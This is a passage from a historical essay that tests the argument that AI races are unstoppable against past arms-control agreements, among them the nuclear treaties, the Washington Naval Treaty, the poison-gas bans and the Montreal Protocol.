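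Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. The nuclear powers gave up much less. They promised to share civilian nuclear technology, not to help other countries get the bomb, and to "pursue" disarmament, with no obligation to achieve it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nuclear material in civilian plants stays there.

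The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Iraq joined but ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

It isn't clear how much of the difference between the forecasts and the count is due to the treaty. McNamara's list was partly based on which countries were capable of building a bomb, and judging by capability had also misled the analysts who saw a missile gap. West Germany had a reason besides the treaty not to build one, since it depended on American troops for its defence and would have risked losing them. But Sweden had spent years researching a bomb before it signed the treaty, so at least one of the forecasts was based on more than industrial capacity.

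### Freezing missiles while warheads multiplied

By the late 1960s both superpowers were developing anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are meant to shoot down incoming missiles. Many American scientists thought these defences would make the arms race worse. Suppose 300 of a country's missiles would survive a surprise attack, and its rival builds defences that can stop 200 of them. The country will want at least 200 more missiles to keep its ability to retaliate, and the rival will then want more defences.

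Soviet leaders were especially worried about American anti-ballistic missile (ABM) technology, while American leaders were especially worried about the number of Soviet missiles. Opposition to the Vietnam War had also turned Congress against new weapons, and in 1969 the Senate approved money for President Nixon's ABM system by a single vote. If the arms race continued, the Soviet Union would keep building missiles, and Congress might not give Nixon the money to respond.

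In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements, together known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The ABM Treaty limited each country to two missile-defense sites, later reduced to one. A five-year Interim Agreement froze land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, and capped launchers on submarines. Each country checked the other's compliance by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with these satellites or hide things from them.

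The Interim Agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States had already begun to fit its missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and the Soviet Union soon did the same. Cameron notes that the United States expected to have about 3,200 of these warheads by the time the freeze expired in 1977.

Multiple warheads make a surprise attack more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires all 1,000 missiles destroys 500 silos and has no missiles left. With three per missile, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and still have 333. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated SALT I for Nixon, said he wished he had thought through the consequences of multiple warheads more carefully. The economist Thomas Schelling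 complained in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks" because negotiators argued over numbers of weapons and neglected the race in technology.

The ABM Treaty held up better, with one major violation. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow one. After denying it for years, the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down. The treaty ended in June 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against countries such as North Korea. It had given the required six months' notice.

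### Burning missiles in front of inspectors

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any capital in Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to install 572 American missiles in response, while offering to negotiate. The Soviets feared one type, the Pershing II, because it could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes. They walked out of the talks in November 1983 when the first American missiles arrived.

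The talks resumed in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and in December 1987 he and President Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including those with conventional warheads. By the 1991 deadline, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

The inspections were far more intrusive than any Khrushchev had refused. Each side's inspectors watched the other burn, crush or blow up its missiles, and a team from each country lived outside one of the other's missile factories. The Americans had demanded the right to inspect any site at short notice, but they dropped the demand when Gorbachev agreed, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same right in the United States.

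Inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, a similar-looking missile with a longer range that the Soviets could keep. According to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, they could do this with a radiation detector, without opening the missile, because the two missiles' warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons.

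In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. It also complained that China, which had never been a party, had built large numbers of missiles in the forbidden range. Russia has since used a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, against Ukraine with conventional warheads. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that Russia has also deployed the missile to Belarus.

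### From 70,300 warheads to 12,187

The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell by 83 per cent, from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated). The United States and Russia still have about 86 per cent of the total. Over the same period, they negotiated four treaties on long-range weapons.

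| Treaty | Limit on each side's long-range warheads | How they checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I (1991) | 6,000, by the treaty's counting rules | Satellites, data exchanges, inspections | Expired in December 2009 |
| START II (1993) | 3,000 to 3,500 | START I's system, with additions | Never took effect; Russia dropped it in 2002 |
| Moscow Treaty (2002) | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed | No system of its own | New START replaced it in 2011 |
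| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed | Satellites, data exchanges, up to 18 inspections a year | Expired in February 2026 |

START II, the second Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, would have banned putting multiple warheads on land-based missiles, a practice SALT I had not restricted. Russia abandoned START II the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

These treaties were only part of the reason for the fall. They limited deployed weapons, and none required either country to dismantle a warhead. Most of the reduction came in the 1990s, when the Soviet Union had collapsed and both countries had far more warheads than they could use. Some of it began without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and from bases abroad, and eight days later Gorbachev announced similar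 steps. The two countries had no system for checking whether the other followed through. This counts against step 4, since one side held back alone and its rival followed, though Gorbachev's government was by then more afraid of losing control of its weapons than of an American attack.

Verification under New START stopped before the treaty expired. Inspections paused for the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty allowed only one five-year extension, which the two presidents had already used in 2021 (Dumbacher, *Nukes Without Limits*). In September 2025, Putin offered to keep observing the limits for another year, without verification. Trump said the offer "sounds like a good idea to me" (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*), but *New START Expires As U.S.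 Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally replied.

Trump wanted a better treaty because, his officials complained, New START didn't cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons or limit China's growing arsenal. China, with roughly 620 warheads, said it would not join disarmament talks at this stage and that the two largest nuclear powers should cut first. In February Russia said it would respect the treaty's old limits only as long as the United States did. By late September the Kremlin was complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no talks on limits (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented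 summit*, 2026).

Both countries could now quickly deploy more warheads by taking them out of storage. The United States has about 1,900 usable warheads in reserve, and Russia has about 800 for its long-range weapons, as well as its short-range warheads. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, told senators that Russia could nonetheless load extra warheads faster than the United States. The world's total is still falling, but only because the two countries are dismantling retired warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the number of usable warheads rose by about 130 in 2025.

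A fatalist can point out that the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START have all ended, after about thirty, thirty-one and fifteen years respectively. That is a poor record if the aim was to end the nuclear rivalry permanently, but people who want to slow AI often ask for a delay of only a few years.

### Why enemies agreed

Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the classic explanation in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), before any of these treaties existed. They argued that even bitter enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, spending less on preparing for one, and limiting the damage if it comes. Arms control might therefore mean adding weapons, if these made a surprise attack less likely to succeed.

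The ABM Treaty fits this explanation well, since both countries agreed to remain vulnerable so that neither would be tempted to strike first. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow fits it too. The explanation doesn't account as well for the omission of multiple warheads, which were the most important thing to limit if both governments mainly wanted to make a first strike less tempting.

Cameron thinks the superpowers used arms control mainly to protect their joint dominance against threats that could upset it and lead to war, such as a nuclear West Germany, the spread of the bomb to poorer countries, and unrest at home and among their allies. The test ban was part of an unwritten bargain in which West Germany stayed non-nuclear and the Soviets left West Berlin alone. The technological race continued, according to Cameron, because the United States had to convince its allies that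 it would still defend them, or they might build their own bombs. Each agreement therefore came with new American weapons. In 1963, McNamara privately reassured the West German chancellor that both their countries should keep expanding their forces.

If Cameron is right, two leading AI powers might find it easier to agree on keeping dangerous AI away from everyone else than on restraining themselves. Smaller countries would have good reason to resent that, as many resented the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

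Sceptics say that states give up only what they no longer want. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that rivals hostile enough to need arms control are too hostile to agree on it, and that they no longer need it by the time they can agree. The cuts of the 1990s seem to fit this view, and the test ban does to some extent, because both superpowers had just finished enormous series of atmospheric tests and could keep testing underground.

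SALT I fits the sceptics' account less well. Two weeks before Nixon flew to Moscow to sign it, he ordered the mining of North Vietnam's main harbour, where Soviet ships were docked, and the Soviets received him anyway. The missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty were not obsolete either. The Soviet Union scrapped more than 600 SS-20s, some of them only a few years old. The ABM Treaty continued to bind the United States after it had changed its mind about missile defences. Reagan wanted to build them from 1983, but Congress made him keep his tests within the treaty's limits. The treaty ended when a later president wanted defences badly enough to withdraw, so the sceptics are right that a treaty can't bind a great power indefinitely against its will.

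Not wanting a weapon at all is different from not wanting it if the rival goes without. The Americans deployed the Pershing II in response to the Soviet SS-20 and were glad to scrap it in exchange for the SS-20's elimination. A government in a stag hunt likewise prefers not to race if its rival doesn't, and an agreement can give it the assurance it needs to stop. Calling such a weapon unwanted overlooks what the agreement achieved.

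The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, makes a different sceptical argument, that treaties bind only the side that obeys its own laws. It predicts that China would sign an AI agreement intending to cheat, and compares this to Soviet conduct in the Cold War. The Soviets did cheat, at Krasnoyarsk and, much more seriously, on biological weapons. But under the INF Treaty they destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the Americans, with American inspectors watching. The obvious difference between the INF Treaty and the ban on biological weapons is that nobody was checking the Soviet biological laboratories.

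### Maas on the AI arms race

In 2019, Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, disputed the common beliefs that an arms race in military AI is inevitable and that states will ignore any rule on it that conflicts with their interests. He argued from nuclear history that arms races and the spread of weapons can be slowed, steered or sometimes prevented.

One of his reasons is that norms can take hold in institutions and change what governments want. Around 1960, many people expected any serious power to get the bomb eventually. The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped make it something most governments would be ashamed to seek, and they built inspections and export rules around that norm.

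Maas also argues that small, organised communities of experts can get arms control started. The ABM Treaty is a good example. When McNamara told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967 that missile defences were dangerous, Kosygin was indignant because he thought defending one's own people was plainly moral. American scientists had been making the same case as McNamara to Soviet colleagues at private conferences for years, and by 1972 the Soviet Union had accepted strict limits on missile defences. It did so partly because it also feared that American defences would be better than its own. But without the scientists' argument, neither government would have had much reason to think that banning a defensive weapon could make it safer.

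Maas also warns that some systems are so complex, and their parts interact so quickly, that occasional accidents are normal however careful the operators are. In November 1979 American warning computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked the radars and found no sign of an attack. Maas expects many military uses of AI to be prone to such accidents, and concludes that promises to keep them under "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate. An agreement that relied on such promises could fail to prevent accidents even if every party kept it.

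Nuclear history supports Maas better on the spread of weapons than on the race between the superpowers. Far fewer countries got the bomb than Kennedy feared, but the world's stock of warheads roughly doubled between the test ban and 1986, despite the treaties. Timing is another difficulty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and that a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. The superpowers signed the test ban eighteen years after Hiroshima, when both already had hydrogen bombs. If the first superintelligence gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, rivals would have to reach an agreement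 before either has a superintelligence.

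## Agreements on warships, poison gas and the ozone layer

The nuclear treaties don't show whether rivals will hold back without the threat of mutual destruction, but rivals have also tried to do so when they had less to fear. Five naval powers agreed in 1922 to scrap battleships, governments have been trying to ban poison gas since 1899, and in 1987 they began to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. These efforts include some failures that fatalists can fairly cite.

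### The talks that failed in 1912

From 1898 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz built a German fleet meant to reach two-thirds the size of Britain's, so that Britain would have to treat Germany as an equal. Britain built faster in response. In February 1912 its war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to seek a deal. Germany was about to pass a law for still more ships, and it wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, which was more than Britain would give. According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), such talks never had a chance, because neither country would accept a disadvantage and Tirpitz could block any compromise.

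In March Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, publicly proposed a "naval holiday" in which Britain wouldn't build the five capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) it planned for 1913 if Germany didn't build its three. Maurer (2014) recounts that Churchill made similar offers twice more in 1913. The last offer would have saved Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years. The Kaiser answered the first offer with a polite message that such a holiday was possible only between allies.

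The offer was good for Germany because Britain's lead would grow by two ships if both countries built theirs and stay the same if neither did. Germany couldn't catch up by building more, since Churchill had promised two ships for every extra German one. When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 modern capital ships in service or under construction. Germany had 26, or 58 per cent of the British total, still short of Tirpitz's target of two-thirds.

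So racing wasn't Germany's best reply, and step 1 of the fatalist argument was false in its case. But the fleet was Tirpitz's life's work, and Maurer thinks he would have resigned rather than accept a holiday. Tirpitz also feared that a holiday would help his opponents at home, including the treasury and the Social Democrats, by then the largest party in parliament. Many British diplomats also disliked the idea. The proposal's failure supports step 3, at least for governments in which the people who run the race can veto an agreement to end it.

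### The battleship race after the war

Britain, Japan and the United States fought on the same side in the First World War and then began competing to build warships. The United States had begun a programme in 1916 that included 16 capital ships. Japan planned a fleet of eight new battleships and eight battle cruisers, and its naval budget rose nearly fivefold between 1917 and 1921, according to Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons*. The British admiral John Jellicoe estimated that a fleet strong enough to hold off Japan would cost £14 million a year just to operate. Prime Minister David Lloyd George worried that if Britain raced the United States, the Americans might demand harsh repayment terms for Britain's war debt, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*.

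Britain first tried holding back alone. At the end of the war it cancelled three battle cruisers, hoping that the Americans would slow down too. They didn't, and by early 1921 the British government had reluctantly decided to start building again. This is good evidence for step 4, because British restraint had only helped the United States catch up.

On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington with a plan that went further than expected. He proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan build no new capital ships for ten years and scrap 66 that they had or were building. The Associated Press (1921) put the total to be scrapped at 1,878,043 tons. The American share included 15 unfinished ships that had already cost more than $330 million. In his speech, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes,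 1921), Hughes argued that rules about how to compete would not end the competition, and that no country should have to make the sacrifice alone.

Five countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. The text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) sets these limits, in tons:

| | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers | Cruisers and destroyers | Submarines |
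|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | No total (Hughes proposed 450,000) | No total (Hughes proposed 90,000) |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 | No total (Hughes proposed 450,000) | No total (Hughes proposed 90,000) |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | No total (Hughes proposed 270,000) | No total (Hughes proposed 54,000) |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | No total | No total |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | No total | No total |

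New capital ships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Governments had six months after the treaty took effect to disarm the ships they were giving up, and another year to sink them, break them up or turn one into a target. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* puts the total tonnage given up at more than 1.6 million. That was less than Hughes had proposed, partly because Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a nearly finished battleship. In return, the Americans finished two more ships and the British built two new ones.

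The treaty had no inspectors. Each government told the others when it began a replacement ship and how big the ship would be. A battleship takes years to build and is very hard to hide, so nobody could secretly build an extra one. Weight was easier to lie about, and some Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the treaty's 10,000-ton limit.

### How Japan came to accept 60 per cent

Japanese admirals thought they needed 70 per cent of American strength to defeat a fleet that had just crossed the Pacific, but Hughes would offer only 60. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, asked his colleagues in Tokyo, who replied that if the conference broke up, a fiercer race would follow. "It is obvious that the Empire cannot compete with the United States numerically," they wrote, in a message that Costlow quotes. Katō accepted the lower figure, and in exchange the Americans and British agreed not to strengthen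 their bases in places such as Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong. According to The National Interest, Hughes gave up little, since he expected Congress to refuse to pay for such bases anyway. But the agreement left Japan the strongest naval power in the western Pacific.

Another admiral, Katō Kanji, wept when Japan accepted the ratio, and shouted that war with America had begun that day. He was as hostile to the agreement as Tirpitz had been to Churchill's proposal, but he didn't run the Japanese navy. The man who did had planned the big fleet and knew that Japan couldn't afford it. In 1912 Britain would discuss only agreements that kept it clearly superior, but in 1921 it conceded equality in capital ships to the United States. The powers at Washington also settled some of their political quarrels, with treaties on China and the Pacific, whereas Britain had refused to promise the neutrality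 that Germany wanted in return for a naval agreement.

### What the naval treaty changed

Costlow argues that the treaty merely ratified cuts that governments had already chosen. Britain was planning its budgets assuming it would fight no great war for ten years, Congress wanted to save money, and Katō had privately said there was no chance of building his fleet. The political scientist Bruce Berkowitz even suggested that the treaty may have been irrelevant.

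In his chapter of *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994), John Maurer replies that some deal was likely, but not one this drastic. Most people expected the Americans to finish their 1916 ships and the British to build at least eight in response, much as the first nuclear arms treaties let both superpowers keep building. President Harding planned to race if the talks failed. Maurer estimates that after another year, seven more of the American ships would have been over half finished, making them much harder for governments to give up.

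Maurer is more convincing about the new ships than about the old ones. Many of the old ships were obsolete, and their owners would soon have scrapped them without a treaty. Congress might also have refused to pay for some of the new ships. But it had already paid $330 million towards them, and it is hard to believe that all three countries would have abandoned nearly everything they were building if each had decided alone.

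The competition then moved to cruisers. The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, and navies began building up to the maximum size. A conference in Geneva failed to fix this in 1927, because Britain wanted more cruisers than the United States would accept. A 1930 treaty signed in London finally limited the three largest navies' cruisers. By then, Japan's heavy cruisers were the best in the world, and its navy saw them as substitutes for battleships. Aircraft carriers also benefited, since the Washington treaty let countries convert hulls they would otherwise have scrapped. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, credit these rules with helping carriers replace battleships as the most important warships. Still, Goldstein and Maurer's book concludes that the cruiser race was much cheaper and less provocative than the battleship race would have been.

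Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and officers who hated the ratio gained control of its navy. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. The next year Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the treaty's maximum size.

Costlow's more serious charge is that the treaty helped bring on the Pacific war. Britain and the United States rearmed slowly, and in September 1941 a Japanese government paper urged going to war soon, because the American navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn. But for years Congress hadn't paid for all the ships the treaty allowed, so the limits themselves didn't hold the American navy back. Costlow answers that hopes of further limits made Congress reluctant to spend. That may be partly true, but the Depression and general dislike of foreign wars would have made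 it reluctant anyway.

The treaty is a clear counterexample to step 3. Five rivals reached an agreement, could check the most important part of it, and kept to its battleship limits for nearly fifteen years. Even when Japan left, it followed the agreed procedure. The treaty doesn't refute step 4, because restraint had failed when Britain tried it alone.

### The gas ban that failed

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread suffocating or harmful gases. The American delegate, the naval strategist Alfred Mahan, refused to join them. He argued that it made no sense to object to gas while accepting torpedoes, which could drown hundreds of sailors.

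On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, Belgium, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over the French lines. Germany could say that it had kept its promise not to use gas projectiles, because cylinders aren't projectiles, though a 1907 convention also banned poison in general. Britain retaliated with chlorine five months later. By the end of the war, gas had injured about a million people and killed perhaps 90,000, but it hadn't won the war for either side.

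The ban on poison gas is one of the best cases for fatalism. It had a loophole and no means of enforcement, and it failed as soon as a great power thought gas might break a stalemate. The case also shows how short a lead can be, since Germany had the world's best chemical industry but its rivals caught up within months.

The Washington conference produced a new ban on gas in 1922, but the ban never took effect because France objected to the same treaty's rules on submarines. In 1925 governments tried again with the Geneva Protocol, which forbids using poison gas and germ weapons in war but not making or storing them. Many countries reserved the right to respond to gas attacks with gas, which turned the ban into a promise not to use it first. The United States signed the protocol but didn't ratify it until 1975.

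### Why armies kept their gas in storage

Italy had ratified the protocol when it sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed but not ratified, used gas in China from 1937. But apart from a few small or disputed incidents, the main powers did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, though all of them had large stocks. Germany made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent far deadlier than anything the Allies had.

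The best explanation for this restraint is fear of retaliation. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Paul Scharre points out that Japan used gas against Chinese forces who had none, and Germany murdered millions of defenceless people in gas chambers. Neither used it in battle against an enemy who could reply in kind. In July 1944 Churchill, angry about German flying bombs, told his military chiefs to study "drenching" German cities with gas. They advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate against British cities.

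Hitler's advisers mistakenly told him in 1943 that the Allies could probably make tabun too, and this error probably helped to prevent gas warfare. In the missile gap, by contrast, a false belief about a rival's strength sped up an arms race.

Fear of retaliation was not the only reason armies held back from using gas. By 1945 Japan had little ability to answer an American gas attack, and some American officers wanted to use gas against soldiers dug into caves and tunnels. President Roosevelt had promised in 1943 that the United States would never use gas first, and he kept that promise. Many officers also disliked gas because it depended on the weather and slowed their own troops, so their armies had prepared poorly to use it.

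All this makes the protocol's effect hard to measure. Italy used gas despite being bound by it, while the United States, which wasn't bound, held back. The protocol probably marked a line that everyone recognised. Schelling argued that enemies can settle on "no gas" without talking, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much and where.

The wartime restraint counts against step 1, because whether it was better to use gas first depended on what the enemy would do. The restraint held without inspectors because an army would know at once if it was gassed. But it covered only the use of gas. Every major power kept making gas throughout the war, so a fatalist can fairly say that this arms race never stopped.

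### Destroying the stockpiles

In the 1980s Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran, and in March 1988 it killed thousands of Kurds in the town of Halabja. Other governments did little to punish Iraq, but the attacks helped revive negotiations on a complete ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began to sign in January 1993, bans making or keeping chemical weapons as well as using them. It took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Egypt and North Korea never signed, and Israel signed but hasn't ratified.

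Scharre and Lamberth note in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that countries can develop chemical weapons in secret, so a ban may need formal inspections. Inspectors from the Chemical Weapons Convention's organisation in The Hague watch members destroy their weapons. They also visit ordinary chemical plants, since a factory that makes pesticides may be able to make nerve agents. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory, but none has done so.

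Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of this stockpile in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline.

Much of this destruction would probably have happened without the convention. Russia and the United States held about 67,700 of the 72,304 tonnes, and in 1990 Washington and Moscow had already agreed to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. If they had done that and the other six countries had destroyed nothing, about 57,700 tonnes would still have been destroyed, leaving 14,600 tonnes, or a fifth of the total, attributable to the convention. The share could be larger, because the 1990 agreement never took effect and Russia needed years of foreign money to destroy its weapons. India is a clearer example of the convention's influence. In 1992 it said it had no chemical weapons, but in 1997, as a member, it declared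 more than 1,000 tonnes.

Some members have cheated. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb it. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes but hid part of its programme, and the organisation's investigators later found that its air force had gone on using sarin and chlorine. Russia announced in September 2017 that it had destroyed its whole stockpile. Less than six months later, someone poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England with Novichok, a nerve agent of Soviet design. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. The United States has also accused Russia of using a choking agent against Ukrainian soldiers.

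These breaches show that inspectors can miss a small hidden stock, and a few kilograms are enough for an assassination. The breaches haven't led other countries to rebuild their arsenals. The convention is therefore strong evidence against step 3 if the aim is to get rid of armies' stockpiles, but much weaker evidence if even one secret laboratory would be a disaster.

### Rival companies and the ozone layer

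The Montreal Protocol of 1987, often called the most successful environmental treaty, dealt with a commercial rivalry over a shared hazard. The rivalry was not an arms race, because nobody became safer or threatened anyone else by making more ozone-depleting chemicals than a competitor. People still sometimes cite the treaty as proof that rivals can stop a race.

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift up into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's supply, called the theory unproven but promised to stop making CFCs if the evidence became convincing, and began looking for substitutes. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but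 further rules looked unlikely after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980. DuPont soon cut back its research because the substitutes would have cost more than CFCs, and nobody would have bought them without new rules.

In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. The next year DuPont said it could have CFC substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and it supported international limits. It still opposed limits on American companies alone, because foreign producers would have taken their customers. That concern is step 4 of the fatalist argument, and DuPont sensibly concluded that it needed an agreement.

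Governments bargained for their own industries. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans and wanted other countries to do the same. The European Community had unused production capacity and preferred a cap on capacity, which would have let its companies increase production. Some Europeans suspected that DuPont had secretly developed substitutes and wanted a treaty so it could sell them.

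The protocol as signed in September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. Three senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, and in early March 1988 its chairman replied that the evidence didn't justify stopping. Later that month a panel of scientists reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. Governments tightened the treaty in 1990 and 1992, and industrial countries ended nearly all production by 1996. Poorer countries got more time and a fund to pay for the change.

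### Making it costly to stay out

A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol could have gone on selling cheap CFCs while others protected the ozone layer. The treaty therefore required members to stop buying CFCs from non-members, then stop selling CFCs to them, and later stop importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.

Simple numbers show why this mattered. Suppose that giving up CFCs costs a country 5, and its own share of the benefit from doing so is 3. It will stay out whatever others do, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that outsiders also lose 8 times *s* in trade, where *s* is the share of the world market inside the treaty. Joining is better if

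3 + 8*s* > 5

which is true once *s* exceeds a quarter. The trade rules have turned the game into a stag hunt. The treaty also dealt with the fear of going first, because it took effect only after countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992, and eventually every country did.

Giving up CFCs may never have been a prisoner's dilemma for the United States. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that if Americans gave them up alone, they would gain more than a trillion dollars, mostly by avoiding deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. If that estimate was even roughly right, steps 1 and 4 were both false for the largest producer.

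### The fall in emissions

Scientists can measure CFCs in the air, so they don't have to trust what governments report. World emissions of CFC-11, one of the main types, fell from roughly 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s to about 55,000 in the 2000s, most of which leaked from old foam and equipment. After 2012 emissions unexpectedly rose by about 13,000 tonnes a year. Using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories were illegally using CFC-11 to make foam. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 the increase had disappeared. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

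Some of the fall would have come without the treaty, since several countries had restricted spray cans before 1987 and the Antarctic ozone hole would have led to more national bans. Substitutes also contributed, but companies developed them quickly because the treaty guaranteed them customers. DuPont had neglected substitutes when it expected no regulation, and the first large factory for the main new refrigerant opened only in 1990. Without the trade rules and the fund, China and India would probably have expanded production just as richer countries stopped.

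## Why some agreements held and others failed

Supporters of arms control often cite the agreements on battleships, missiles and CFCs. Fatalists can cite the failure to reach a deal on the atomic bomb in 1946, when only one country had it and a deal might have prevented the nuclear arms race. They can also cite the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union began to violate within about a year of signing.

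### A single owner for atomic energy

In early 1946 the American government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, how the world could control atomic energy. Their report, much of it Robert Oppenheimer's work, rejected a simple ban policed by inspectors. A reactor that makes electricity also makes plutonium, so inspectors would have to guess what each government meant to do with it. The committee also doubted that able scientists would want a job that consisted of catching people.

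The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. The authority would do its own research, even on weapons, and supply fuel to national power stations. A national uranium mine would then be a violation in itself, so nobody would have to prove that the uranium was for a bomb. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so a government that seized the ones on its soil would get a head start but not a monopoly.

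Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, asked far more of governments than the United Nations charter, then less than a year old. They think people took such a radical plan seriously because a terrible war had just ended and atomic bombs were expected to destroy cities in the next one. Atomic scientists also campaigned for it. But Zaidi and Dafoe find that support of this kind can be "tenuous and fleeting".

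President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (speech reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He had changed the plan to make punishment of violators certain and to bar permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing it. The original report had relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Acheson thought Baruch's change was a mistake, because a great power that seized the plants would be starting a war regardless of the voting rules. The Soviet Union expected to lose most votes at the United Nations, so it was not going to give up its veto.

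Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-offer. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, told Washington in a telegram that it would "provide for destruction of existing stores of atomic weapons" as well as banning their production and use. All the existing weapons were American. Baruch wanted the United States to reduce its stock in stages, and only after the controls for each stage were working. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that neither country changed its position in the next six months.

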